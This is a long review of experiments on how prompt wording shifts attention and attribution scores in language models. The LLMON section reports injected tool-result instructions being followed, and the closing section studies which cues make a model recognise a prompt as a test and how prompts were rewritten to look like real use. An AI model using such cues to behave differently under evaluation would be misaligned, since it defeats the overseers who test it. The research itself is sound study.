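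They applied the metric to 50 open models, using multiple-choice questions and five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. The scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the answer changed, about half of the substantial effects reversed sign, as would be expected if the signs under the two prompts were unrelated. Only 2.7 to 6.8 percent kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most effects changed sign, more than doubled, or shrank by more than half.

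Qin and colleagues conclude that models can be unstable internally even when their answers agree. This finding is important, but the method observes only outputs on masked questions, not the model's internal computation. Those outputs may vary more than the model's response to the full question. The answer can also stay the same while its log-odds change. The interaction effects must then change too, because they add up to the difference in log-odds between the full question and the fully masked one.

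Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Models with instruction tuning were almost always less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were generally less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models. This held even when both used a similar number of parameters per token.
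- Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first example helped most.

Qin and colleagues found the same patterns with paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks. This makes the four factors more credible than the exact sensitivity scores, which depend on the metric. Qin and colleagues suggest that in mixture-of-experts models, a new template may send the same words to different experts. This would fit the jumps Nguyen found when computing IG on such a model.

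All four factors mainly stabilized the effects of small groups of words. Large groups were the least stable and improved little. Qin and colleagues infer that stable complex patterns are hard for models to learn, but part of the result may come from how the effects are calculated, which would make large groups less stable even if the model treated them no differently. In the basic formula, the effect of a ten-word group combines 1,024 outputs with alternating signs. If rewording shifts each output independently by a typical amount σ, the group's effect shifts by about 32σ, compared with 2σ for a pair. These figures are only a rough guide, because real shifts are not independent and the researchers' full procedure also searches for the decomposition with the smallest total effects.

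### A proof about correlated features

Words in a prompt often carry overlapping information, as "superb" and "wonderful" do in the same review. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that such overlap limits what any ranking can achieve. They studied models that predict an outcome from a table of features, such as income and debt. Their theorem concerns three properties:

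- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution score for j is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model trained in the same way.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if one trained model scores j higher than k and another scores k higher than j. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also ranks j above k for the model that scores k higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

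Equally good models can disagree about which of two features matters more. If the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure doesn't favor either, each should rank higher in about half the models. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumor size had a correlation of 0.98, and the flip rate for their order was 48 percent across 50 models trained with different random seeds. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. This makes the ranking more stable but incomplete.

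They also looked for the same problem in attention, using DistilBERT and ten test sentences. When they created ten versions of the model by adding random noise to its attention parameters, 88 percent of neighboring word pairs had a flip rate above 10 percent. When they fine-tuned the model with five different seeds, a more realistic test, the figure was only 14.5 percent. With five models, one dissenting model is enough to pass the 10 percent threshold. The average Spearman correlation between whole-sentence rankings was 0.637 with added noise and 0.956 after fine-tuning. Added noise may also make a model worse, whereas the theory is about models that are equally good.

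Caraker and colleagues call the attention results preliminary evidence and "not a formal extension" of the theorem. They point out that attention weights violate one of the assumptions behind their numerical results, and that token positions do not correspond neatly to groups of correlated features.

Their definition of stability also concerns retrained models, whereas studies of prompt wording change the prompt and keep the model fixed. The short proof still works with wordings in place of models. If "superb" has the higher score under wording A and "thin" has it under wording B, no single complete ranking can be faithful to both. But the argument that reversals should be common does not apply to rewording, because it relies on the randomness of training, so experiments are needed to find out how often rewording reverses a ranking.

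### Method, model or correct answer

Suppose the score of "superb" falls from 1.6 under instruction A to 0.8 under instruction B. To find out why, a researcher can test the word under each instruction, for example by replacing it with "adequate" and measuring how far the lead of "positive" over "negative" drops. If the lead drops by about 1.5 logits both times, the word matters equally under both instructions, and the change in score probably comes from the attribution method, perhaps because of too few IG steps, a poor baseline or random sampling.

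If the lead drops by 1.5 logits under A and 0.7 under B, the scores reflect a real difference in how much the word affects the model's output. Whether that difference is a flaw depends on the instructions. A and B call for the same judgment, so the word should matter about equally under both. The difference is even more clearly a flaw when the prompts differ only by a capital letter, as in the templates that Qin and colleagues used.

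Sometimes the change in attribution is correct. If the question in B were whether the review was positive about the plot, "thin" should gain credit and "superb" should lose it. Dehghani and colleagues saw a similar shift when they added "from women's perspective" to the question about the meaning of life. Credit moved toward the new words, as it should if they changed the answer. This doesn't show whether the shift was the right size, and GPT-3.5 tended to give more weight to "women" than to "men" in the matching prompt.

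A word's IG score need not equal the effect of replacing that word, so in the replacement test it is more useful to compare how the two change from A to B, preferably with several replacement words. Unchanged scores need testing too. If a method gives "superb" 1.6 under both instructions but replacing the word matters only under A, its scores fail to reflect that difference.

The hardest case is when a review contains words with similar meanings. If the review called the acting "superb and wonderful", the model might rely mainly on "superb" under A and on "wonderful" under B, and answer "positive" both times. A faithful method would report this switch, even though either word is a good reason for the answer. To check whether the model made this switch, the researcher would have to replace each word on its own and both together.

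## Experiments on how wording changes attention

Since 2022, researchers have compared attention weights across prompts that differ in the symbols in their worked examples, the instruction before a sentence or the role given to the model. RIDE, published in March 2026, is the study most closely related to the film critic prefix. It measures how much attention still goes to a question's key words after a prefix is added.

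### A prefix that names the subject

Zhang and colleagues designed RIDE to test a belief about routing, which means sending each request to the part of a system that suits it best. The belief is that a signal naming the task makes a model's internal activity sparser and its answers more certain. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 200 questions in each of three domains (mathematics, strict formatting and commonsense). The prefixes they added to the prompts were either a correct, wrong or meaningless tag, such as "[RouteTag=math]", or an expert sentence.

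For mathematics, the full expert sentence was "You are a Math Expert. Please solve the problem step by step." It assigned a role and also asked for steps, so any effect could come from the request for steps.

For each domain, the researchers drew up a list of keywords, starting from words such as "equation" and "integer" for mathematics. They measured the keywords' attention share in the last layer, after removing special tokens such as the start marker and rescaling the other weights. This table gives the average change in that share compared with no prefix, read from two positions:

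| Model | Correct tag, last prompt token | Expert sentence, last prompt token | Correct tag, first generated token | Expert sentence, first generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.039 | −0.037 | −0.059 | −0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.041 | −0.040 | −0.049 | −0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.015 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.018 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that in Llama and Qwen the prefix partly substitutes for the keywords, because it already names the subject. In Mistral, the prefix seems to strengthen attention to the keywords instead.

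The change varied a lot across questions. Llama's standard errors imply a standard deviation of at least 0.07, about twice the average change. A question without keywords has a share of zero, and many school word problems contain no word like "equation" or "integer". The share probably fell a lot on some questions and did not change on others.

### Whether dilution explains the falls

Attention to the keywords could have fallen in Llama and Qwen because the added text diluted it. Measuring attention with the meaningless tag could have tested this, but RIDE reports attention results only for the correct tag and the expert sentence. Zhang and colleagues report that the meaningless tag hardly changed the density of the model's internal vectors. This is weak evidence about attention, because an added token can take attention weight from the keywords without changing that density.

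Prefix length alone is unlikely to explain the falls. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, the tag adds about six and the expert sentence adds about 14. If every token received equal attention, the tag would lower the keywords' share by 5.7 percent and the sentence would lower it by 12.3 percent. The sentence should then have caused about twice the fall, but Llama's two falls were nearly equal. To match them, the keywords' original share would have to be 0.69 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, which is impossible because the original prompt is the same.

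A prefix can also draw more attention than its length suggests. If the tag and the sentence each took a fifth of the attention, either one would lower a keyword share of 0.20 to 0.16, close to the observed change. A meaningless tag might have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report the keywords' share without a prefix, so readers can't check how much of the fall this could explain. Rescaling the attention weights within the question alone would have removed most of the problem.

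Dilution cannot explain the rise in Mistral's share, because it can only lower a share. Keywords in the prefix itself may have contributed, but they are probably not the main cause. The expert sentence for commonsense questions includes "choose", "most" and "option", which are all on that domain's keyword list, but Mistral's share rose almost as much with the tag, which contains none of these words.

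### Attention shifts and the stability of answers

RIDE also tested whether the shift in attention goes with more stable answers. It measured stability mainly by entropy, which is low when the model gives most of the probability to a few possible next tokens. Using the expert sentence, the researchers correlated the change in each answer's average entropy with the change in keyword attention at the first generated token.

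The correlation between attention and changes in entropy was 0.229 in Qwen, 0.117 in Llama and −0.072 in Mistral. Squaring these figures shows that attention accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in entropy changes in Qwen and less than 2 percent in the other two models. Attention was generally even more weakly linked to how much the meaning of a model's answers varied when it answered the same prompt five times.

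The evidence for even these small correlations is weaker than the published p-values suggest. Those values imply about 3,000 observations, but there were only about 600 questions. The model answered each question five times, so the analysis may have counted every answer as a separate observation. With 600 independent observations, Mistral's correlation would no longer be statistically significant. The average shifts in attention are large enough that they would still be significant.

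Internal density changed more consistently than attention. Zhang and colleagues measured density with Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all entries of a vector have the same size and 1 when only one entry is nonzero. In the early and middle layers, the correct tag and the expert sentence lowered sparsity by 0.003 to 0.017 in every model, raising density, which is the opposite of what the routing belief predicts. With the expert sentence, the paper's table gives correlations between density and entropy of 0.309 for Qwen, 0.191 for Mistral and 0.141 for Llama. The text describes a link in Qwen and correlations near zero in the other two models, but the table's figures suggest that the models differ in degree.

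### Competing instructions

RIDE's attention results come from the last layer, which may be a poor layer to measure. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (October 2026), Shbita, Hind and colleagues measured attention at every layer of a model whose prompt contained several instructions. LLMON is a notation that wraps each instruction and each piece of data in a labeled block. A separate execution block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use.

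The researchers trained two of IBM's Granite-4.1 models to follow this notation. They compared attention in the smaller one, with three billion parameters, with that in an ordinary instruction-tuned version. Their Instruction Focus Ratio (IFR) is

IFR = A(target) / (A(target) + A(distractors)),

where A is the total attention that falls on a group of tokens, the target is the instruction named in the execution block, and the distractors are the other instructions. They read attention from the final generated token and averaged over heads.

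IFR leaves out attention sinks and everything else that isn't an instruction. This makes it useful for comparing prompts of different lengths, but it doesn't show how much attention the instructions receive. For example, IFR is 67 percent when the target receives attention of 0.20 and the distractors 0.10, and also when they receive 0.02 and 0.01.

In the main example, the prompt contained instructions to summarize, count words and translate, and the execution block selected counting. At layer 31, the model trained on LLMON had an IFR of 71.4 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the ordinary model. One distractor received 47.5 percent of the ordinary model's attention to the labeled parts of the prompt, while the correct instruction received 14.5 percent.

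The full layer-by-layer profile also rests on this one example. The two models looked alike for the first 20 layers and separated from layer 22 on. Shbita and colleagues also averaged the IFR over an unstated number of prompts at five layers:

| Layer | Trained on LLMON | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86.5% | 25.8% |
| 28 | 87.2% | 37.7% |
| 31 | 63.8% | 15.3% |
| 34 | 75.8% | 26.3% |
| 39 (last) | 28.0% | 17.2% |

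The averages support the example at layer 31. The gap between the models was 61 percentage points at layer 25 but only 11 at the last layer, so a study that looks only at the last layer can miss much larger differences in earlier ones. If RIDE's models behave similarly, their prefixes could have had larger effects in earlier layers, though nobody has tested this.

The comparison puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage because both models received the same tokens, including markers that only the other model had learned to interpret. The ordinary model had not been trained to use the execution block to tell which of the three instructions to follow, so its low IFR doesn't show that it would favor a distractor if the prompt said "count the words and ignore the other requests" in plain English.

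The IFR is also measured late, at the final generated token, when each model has already written its answer. If one model has counted words and the other has translated, their attention may differ only because their answers do. Measuring the IFR at the last prompt token would show where attention goes before the answer begins.

Shbita and colleagues also define leakage as the share of attention on all labeled parts of the prompt that goes to distracting instructions and data. For the ordinary model in the example, they report leakage of 49.9 percent, but in their breakdown by part, two distracting instructions alone account for 69.3 percent, so the two percentages must be based on different totals. The difference doesn't affect the IFR, which is a ratio within one breakdown.

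After training on LLMON, the three-billion-parameter model followed a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's result 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 99.2 percent for the ordinary version. The change in attention fits this result, but the researchers do not claim that it caused the improvement. The experiment varied the training and kept the prompt the same, so it is only indirect evidence about wording.

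### Earlier comparisons, 2022 to 2025

In an early comparison, *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) changed the symbols in step-by-step examples given to Google's PaLM-62B. Replacing numbers with Greek letters in the math examples, so that "5 + 4 = 9" became "α + λ = π", hardly affected accuracy on new math problems. Accuracy was 27.4 percent with the original examples. With Greek letters, it was 25.7 percent according to the main text and 28.2 percent according to an appendix table. A similar change lowered accuracy on questions about dates from 45.2 to 37.4 percent.

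The attention patterns for the two versions looked nearly identical. To compute them, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh kept only the ten largest weights at each reading position. For each token in the worked examples, they then took the highest weight it received from any position in the new question or the model's answer, and averaged the results over questions, heads and layers. The patterns also agreed closely in individual layers.

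This is weak evidence that the model processed both versions the same way. The researchers compared heat maps by eye and gave no measure of similarity. Taking the maximum can also hide large changes, because a token that receives a weight of 0.3 from one position scores the same as one that receives 0.3 from 20.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a prompt's wording changes attention. It compared LLaMA with two instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, each in 7- and 13-billion-parameter sizes. The inputs were sentences from science articles, either alone or after "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:".

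Gao and colleagues compared attention among the words of the original sentence with

D(A, B) = ½ × Σ [KL(Aᵢ‖Bᵢ) + KL(Bᵢ‖Aᵢ)],

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the attention weights read from word i without and with the instruction, and the sum covers all words. KL(p‖q) is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of weights are the same. For one word with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in one run and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other, D is about 0.085. The paper calls this Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that measure compares each set of weights with their average. The formula here is a symmetric version of KL divergence, and it has no upper limit.

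The instruction changed attention in the shallow layers of all the models. In the deep layers, the effect shrank in LLaMA but grew in the tuned models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Putting five random words in front of the sentence did not produce this difference. The tuned models' deep layers therefore seem to respond to something in an instruction that random words lack, which could be its grammar or its meaning.

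Dilution is less concerning here than in RIDE because Gao and colleagues dropped the start marker and rescaled the weights within the original sentence. They seem to have averaged over heads before rescaling, so the correction is approximate.

In *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed how a prompt describes its examples. They gave XGLM-7.5B and Alpaca four sample translations under headings such as "Examples with similar words" and "Examples with similar syntax". Headings with random nouns in place of "words" and "syntax" still improved translation in most cases, compared with a prompt without headings. They concluded that the format of the prompt matters more than the meaning of the descriptions.

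They also measured attention from the last prompt token to these nouns, averaged over heads, in all 32 layers. In the shallow layers of Alpaca, the meaningful nouns received more attention than the random ones. In the deeper layers they received less, especially in the last layer. In XGLM, this reversal occurred only for the first noun.

Tang and colleagues interpret this as the model forgetting the meaningful words as it begins to generate. But the last position may attend less to a noun because earlier layers have already passed on its content. A random noun may also receive attention because it is unexpected or splits into more tokens.

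Newer models may rely less on worked examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested recent models, including the Qwen2.5 series, on two sets of math problems and concluded that the models tend to ignore the examples and focus on the instructions. Their clearest evidence is behavioral. Accuracy usually changed little when they replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" or shuffled all the words in them.

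This differs from the 2022 results. PaLM-62B tolerated new symbols, but when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh removed the text around the equations, its accuracy on math problems fell to 10.0 percent, about the same as without worked solutions. Cheng and colleagues found that examples still helped older models such as LLaMA2-7B, but helped stronger models mainly by getting them to put the answer in the form the scoring software required. Findings about attention to examples in PaLM may therefore not apply to current models.

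### Comparing the studies

The studies measured attention in different ways:

| Study | What changed | Layers | Read from | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | Symbols in examples | Average, and each layer | New question and answer (maximum) | Averaged |
| Gao and colleagues | Instruction before a sentence | Each layer | Every word of the sentence | Averaged |
| Tang and colleagues | Nouns describing examples | Each layer | Last prompt token | Averaged |
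| RIDE, by Zhang and colleagues | Prefix before a question | Last | Last prompt token and first generated token | Not stated |
| Shbita and colleagues | Training of the model | Each layer in one example, five layers on average | Final generated token | Averaged |

The most consistent finding, reported by Gao et al., Tang et al. and Shbita et al., is that shallow and deep layers behave differently. In Alpaca, whether meaningful or random nouns seem to receive more attention depends on the layer. A result from the last layer alone, such as RIDE's, therefore can't be taken to represent the whole model.

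Gao and colleagues found that an instruction has a growing effect on attention among the words of the sentence after it in the deep layers of tuned models. Tang and colleagues found that meaningful descriptions themselves receive less attention in the deep layers. Both results can be true if the shallow layers copy information from an instruction into later positions, where it changes how the deep layers process the sentence.

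Results from RIDE and the 2024 study partly support the idea that exact wording can matter less than expected. A short tag and a full expert sentence had almost the same effect on keyword attention, and random nouns worked about as well as meaningful ones. But the random words in Gao and colleagues' experiment did not have the same effect as a real instruction. What a prompt asks for may matter more than how it describes its examples, although no study has tested both in the same model.

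The effect sizes can't be compared because the studies measure different things. RIDE's 0.04 is a fall in the share of attention to nearly the whole prompt, while an IFR of 71 percent is a share of attention to the instructions alone. Gao and colleagues' divergence is a sum of changes from every word in a sentence, not a share.

Another limitation of most of these studies is that they average over heads, which can hide changes in single heads. Finding the heads that matter requires intervening on each head separately. Even without interventions, Zhang and colleagues could learn much more from RIDE by measuring attention under the meaningless and wrong tags, at every layer and within the question only. If the correct tag lowered keyword attention and the meaningless tag did not, dilution would be a much less likely explanation.

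## Experiments on how wording changes gradient-based attributions

Only a handful of experiments compare gradient-based scores across prompts or across versions of a model. The first, a July 2023 workshop paper, tested whether reasoning steps in a prompt make the scores more stable when the question changes. That paper and most later ones used gradient × input or the gradient norm, which need only one backward pass. A few used Integrated Gradients (IG), including a September 2026 study of what makes a prompt look like a test.

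### Reasoning steps and reworded questions

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, studied prompts whose worked examples show reasoning before each answer. Their main model was GPT-J, with six billion parameters. They used 50 questions from each of four datasets (film reviews, coin flips, school math and commonsense) and put eight worked examples before each question. A film-review example in the standard prompts ended with just "The answer is positive," while the reasoning prompts added a statement before the answer that words such as "loves" and "beautiful" are positive.

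The researchers marked by hand the words a person would need to answer each question, such as the numbers in a math problem. They scored these words with gradient × input and the gradient norm, each in an ordinary and a contrastive form. Both methods attributed the token that gave the final answer to all the tokens before it, including any reasoning the model had written.

Wu, Shen and colleagues expected reasoning prompts to raise the scores of the relevant words, but in GPT-J the scores fell on all four datasets and with all four methods. They suspect that the longer text dilutes the scores, but extra tokens do not automatically lower a gradient score. The model's reasoning is a more likely cause. Once the model has written that a phrase is "positively connotated", the answer follows from that sentence, and the gradient treats the sentence as fixed. The scores therefore leave out whatever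 the question contributed to the reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the word "positively" had a marked influence on the answer, which fits this explanation.

They rewrote the coin and math questions with new sentence structures but much the same vocabulary. For example, "Jamey flips the coin. Teressa flips the coin." became "Jamey and Teressa both flip the coin." In GPT-J, the average score of the relevant words differed considerably between the original and reworded questions with standard prompts, but much less with reasoning prompts. Two smaller models showed the same pattern, except for GPT-Neo on the coin questions.

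### Smaller scores also vary less

Wu, Shen and colleagues conclude that reasoning prompts make the scores more robust. But these prompts also made the scores smaller, and small numbers have small differences. The following invented figures show the problem:

| Prompt | Original question | Reworded question | Difference | Difference relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 14 | 4 | 33% |
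| With reasoning | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 33% |

The absolute difference is ten times smaller with reasoning, but rewording changed both scores by the same proportion. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean absolute score would correct for this difference in scale, as would a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores. The paper reports neither and relies on plots whose vertical axes cover different ranges.

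The claim may still hold for GPT-J on the math problems, where the researchers describe the scores as relatively constant before they mention the smaller axis. In the other comparisons, their argument depends on the difference between the axes.

The researchers reworded both the worked examples and the questions, but kept the explanations in the coin prompts word for word. A reworded reasoning prompt therefore shared more text with its original than a reworded standard prompt did, which could make its scores steadier.

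GPT-J also solved only one of the 50 original math questions with standard prompts and two with reasoning prompts, so nearly all the gradient scores for math explain wrong answers. And gradient scores may be faithful under one wording but not another, as Basu and Chakraborty found with GPT-2.

In another test, the researchers ran five questions per dataset 20 times each, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The scores of the relevant words clustered more tightly with reasoning prompts. Here too, the spread should be measured in relative terms, and another problem is that the answer being explained can change between runs. With a standard prompt, the model usually writes "The answer is" and then the answer, so the text before the answer hardly varies. Two runs with the same answer would then have identical scores, and nearly all the spread would come from explaining different answers.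 On the math questions, GPT-J gave between 9 and 16 different answers in 20 runs. Explaining one fixed answer in every run would have removed this source of variation.

### Later work on reasoning

Wu, Shen and colleagues left larger models for later work, although reasoning prompts improve accuracy mainly in those models. Nobody seems to have repeated their rewording test on one. Later studies have mostly examined how a model uses its own reasoning:

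- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which introduced the AT2 method, used the gradient norm as a baseline for comparison. It scored both the documents in a prompt and the model's earlier reasoning.
- *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) multiplied attention weights by their gradients in prompts with worked reasoning. The products looked so much like the attention weights alone that the paper recommends attention as an approximate substitute. Some of this resemblance is inevitable, because the attention weight is one of the two factors.
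- Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided the reasoning of four models into units and estimated how much each unit changed the log-probability of later text. Their method does not use gradients. They found clear differences in the structure of the reasoning between models and between subjects.

These studies show that researchers can attribute answers in models that reason well, but not whether reasoning makes a model's use of the question depend less on how it is worded.

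### Before and after instruction tuning

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. It compares LLaMA with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, to find out whether this training makes the model rely more on the instruction while it writes its response.

They started with gradient × input, as an estimate of how far the probability of a response token would fall if a prompt token's embedding became zero. Models tend to give common words higher probabilities than rare ones, so these raw scores are hard to compare across response tokens. The researchers therefore divided each score by the highest score for the same response token, multiplied by ten and rounded up. They set scores of seven or less to zero to reduce noise. Finally, they combined a prompt token's scores over the whole response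 into an importance density,

density = ‖S‖₁ / ‖S‖₄,

where S is the list of scores, ‖S‖₁ is their sum, and ‖S‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers.

A prompt token that scores 10 for one response token and 0 for the rest has a density of 1, while one that scores 10 for four response tokens has a density of 40/14.1, or 2.8. Density is thus higher for tokens that influence many parts of the response. If two tokens have the same total, the one with the lower maximum gets the higher density. For example, scores of 9 and 9 give 1.68, while 8 and 10 give 1.65. The paper states the opposite.

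The researchers marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and judged whether each response followed it. A response could count as following the instruction even if its facts were wrong. The average densities of the instruction words, after a further rescaling to make prompts comparable, were:

| Prompts | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
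| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

In Vicuna, instruction words had a wider influence when the model followed the instruction. Vicuna also had higher averages than LLaMA, which Wu, Yao and colleagues attribute to better recognition of instruction words. But Vicuna's averages may be higher only because it follows instructions more often. On two of the three datasets, LLaMA's average is close to Vicuna's average for instructions Vicuna did not follow. Reporting separate averages for the instructions LLaMA followed and those it did not would have helped to show which explanation is right.

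Each model also wrote its own responses, and a longer response gives a prompt word more tokens to influence. The paper discards responses of fewer than five tokens, but it is unclear whether the final rescaling fully corrects for length.

Two cases in the appendix show how importance density can mislead. In one, Vicuna was asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, and it repeated the question several times in slightly different forms. The instruction words had a strong influence throughout because the model was copying them. In the other, Vicuna rewrote a wordy sentence as the prompt requested, but the influence came mainly from "The sentence you" and the labels "Input:" and "Output:" rather than from "Rewrite".

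Wu, Yao and colleagues conclude that a tuned model can appear to follow instructions without actually doing so, but the attribution method could equally be at fault. Opening words and template markers often receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, and a single gradient can miss a word whose effect has saturated. Deleting "Rewrite" and generating a new response would better test whether the model used the word.

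The study suggests that changing a prompt's instruction may affect base and tuned models differently. Gao and colleagues found a similar difference in attention, where instructions had a growing effect in the deep layers of tuned models only. Neither study compared several wordings of the same instruction.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used IG in a similar way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In its example, IG on the fine-tuned model highlighted "headache". Subtracting the original model's scores showed that "mild" had gained the most importance, which was not visible from the fine-tuned model's scores alone. The same subtraction would work for two prompt wordings, but only for the words they share.

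### From a change in wording to a change in probability

The upper bound that Liu and Chu put on the effect of rewording comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. They treat the log-probability of the answer, log p, as a function of the last position's vector h at a chosen layer. For two prompts with the same meaning, whose vectors h₀ and h₁ differ by Δh, the expansion is

log p(h₁) = log p(h₀) + g · Δh + R.

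Here g is the gradient at h₀, and the remainder R shrinks with the square of the distance ‖Δh‖. Without R, the change in log-probability is

g · Δh = ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and Δh. The bound, ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, is the largest size this can have, because a cosine never exceeds 1.

The actual change depends heavily on the angle between g and Δh. If ‖g‖ is 0.1 and ‖Δh‖ is 70, the bound is 7, enough to multiply the answer's probability by about 1,100. But two random directions in a 3,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.02, which would make the actual change only 0.14. The directions inside a model are not random, so this example only illustrates how loose the bound can be.

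Liu and Chu calculated the bound for 11 models with up to four billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In every model, the bound rose even though the gradient shrank, as seen in Llama 3.2 3B. In some layers of the older Pythia and GPT-2 models, the distance suddenly dropped, but the gradient jumped at the same point and kept the bound from falling far.

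These opposite movements may largely be due to scale, because normalization cancels the length of the vectors. If all the vectors become ten times longer, the distance grows tenfold, the gradient shrinks to a tenth, and their product stays the same.

Liu and Chu found in one check that the bound can be higher even when the actual difference in log-probability between prompts is much lower. This happened when they replaced the answer letter with a random digit as the target.

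IG could avoid the approximation. If h₀ is the baseline and h₁ is the input, the scores add up to log p(h₁) − log p(h₀), however far apart the vectors are, because IG satisfies completeness. The scores would still cover only the last position, whereas rewording also changes the vectors at other positions.

Liu and Chu's intervention gives some idea of how much those other positions matter. On Qwen1.5-4B, with a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer differed by an average of 2.49 between prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. They then copied the vector from one prompt into the run of the other:

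| Depth of the copied vector | Remaining difference in log-probability |
|---|---|
| No copying | 2.49 |
| One quarter | 1.66 |
| One half | 1.06 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 |

They seem to have copied only the vector at the last position, so the original wording elsewhere in the prompt could still affect later layers. Even three quarters of the way through the model, 29 percent of the difference remained. Copying the vectors at every position would have removed the whole difference.

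### Behavioral sensitivity and prompt templates

Liu and Chu also compared their bound with PromptSensiScore (PSS). For each question, PSS is the fraction of template pairs in which the model is right under one template and wrong under the other. The model's score is the average over questions. If a model answers a question correctly under 9 of 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs differ in this way, so the score for that question is 0.41. With 12 templates, the highest possible score is 0.55.

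Within each model series, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PSS. One would expect this if the bound captures something real, but each series has only two or three models. These models also differ in size and accuracy, and either could affect both numbers. The relationship does not hold across series, where differences in vector length and training would make the bounds hard to compare.

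The distance ‖Δh‖ also depended on the type of edit. Typos usually moved the vector farthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitalization and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This agrees with the behavioral results of Romanou and colleagues, in which typos and spacing errors did more harm than paraphrases. Liu and Chu's findings about word order are inconsistent. They write in the main text that shifting or reordering a template's tokens moves the vector farther than replacing a word with a synonym, but in the appendix they report the opposite "in all cases".

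Their most surprising result is that templates affect logits more than questions do in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. They fitted a regression that predicts a logit from the template and the question, then calculated how much of the variation each explained.

This result does not show that templates have more influence on which answer the model chooses, because a template can raise or lower the logits of all the answer letters together. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", where a letter is a likely next token, while others stop after the last option, where a line break may be more likely. Suppose "A" and "B" have logits of 12 and 10 under one template and 5 and 3 under another. Both logits change by 7, but "A" still leads by 2. Repeating the analysis with the difference between the correct letter's logit and the highest logit among the other letters would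 show how much templates affect the choice.

### What makes a prompt look like a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary used IG to find the words that lead a model to label a prompt as a test. They had another language model write 300 prompts, with everyday and test-like versions of similar tasks. In the everyday version of one pair, someone adding an exercise to a tutoring app asks for the probability of drawing a heart from a deck of cards. The test version begins with "Task:" and lists four possible answers.

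The researchers ran IG on Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, with a zero baseline, 50 steps and the logit of "Evaluation" minus that of "Deployment" as the target. Multiple-choice markers and impersonal, formal phrasing had positive scores, meaning they pushed the models toward "Evaluation". Phrases that suggested real use had negative scores. The researchers later gave these phrases to an editing model as patterns for making test prompts sound like workplace messages.

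The top 5 percent of tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 percent in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches surface patterns, while the larger one processes the meaning of the whole prompt.

The difference in concentration is large, but it supports only part of this conclusion. Scores can be spread out because a model uses many small formatting cues, or because IG is noisier on that model. Adding up the scores of formatting tokens and content words separately would be a more direct test. The comparison also involves only two models, which differ in context length as well as size.

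The prompts limited what IG could find because the researchers built them around two kinds of cue, formatting and artificial names or data. This gave a model little opportunity to show that it recognized a known benchmark. When the researchers asked the models to explain their labels, formatting and artificial inputs were the main reason in 90 percent of Phi-3 Mini's explanations and 60 percent of Phi-3 Medium's. This is consistent with the IG results, though a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

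They also had a model rewrite 200 prompts to remove the test-like features, which changed the label for 59.5 percent of prompts in Phi-3 Mini and 48 percent in Phi-3 Medium. But the rewriting model could change whole sentences, so this does not show that the high-scoring tokens caused the label changes.

### The forced choice and the masked instruction

The instruction around each prompt told the model to answer with one word, either "Evaluation" or "Deployment". This gives IG a clear target, but the scores apply only to the model's answer when it is asked whether a text is a test. They do not show that the model would notice a test without being asked, or that the same words would change its behavior if it did.

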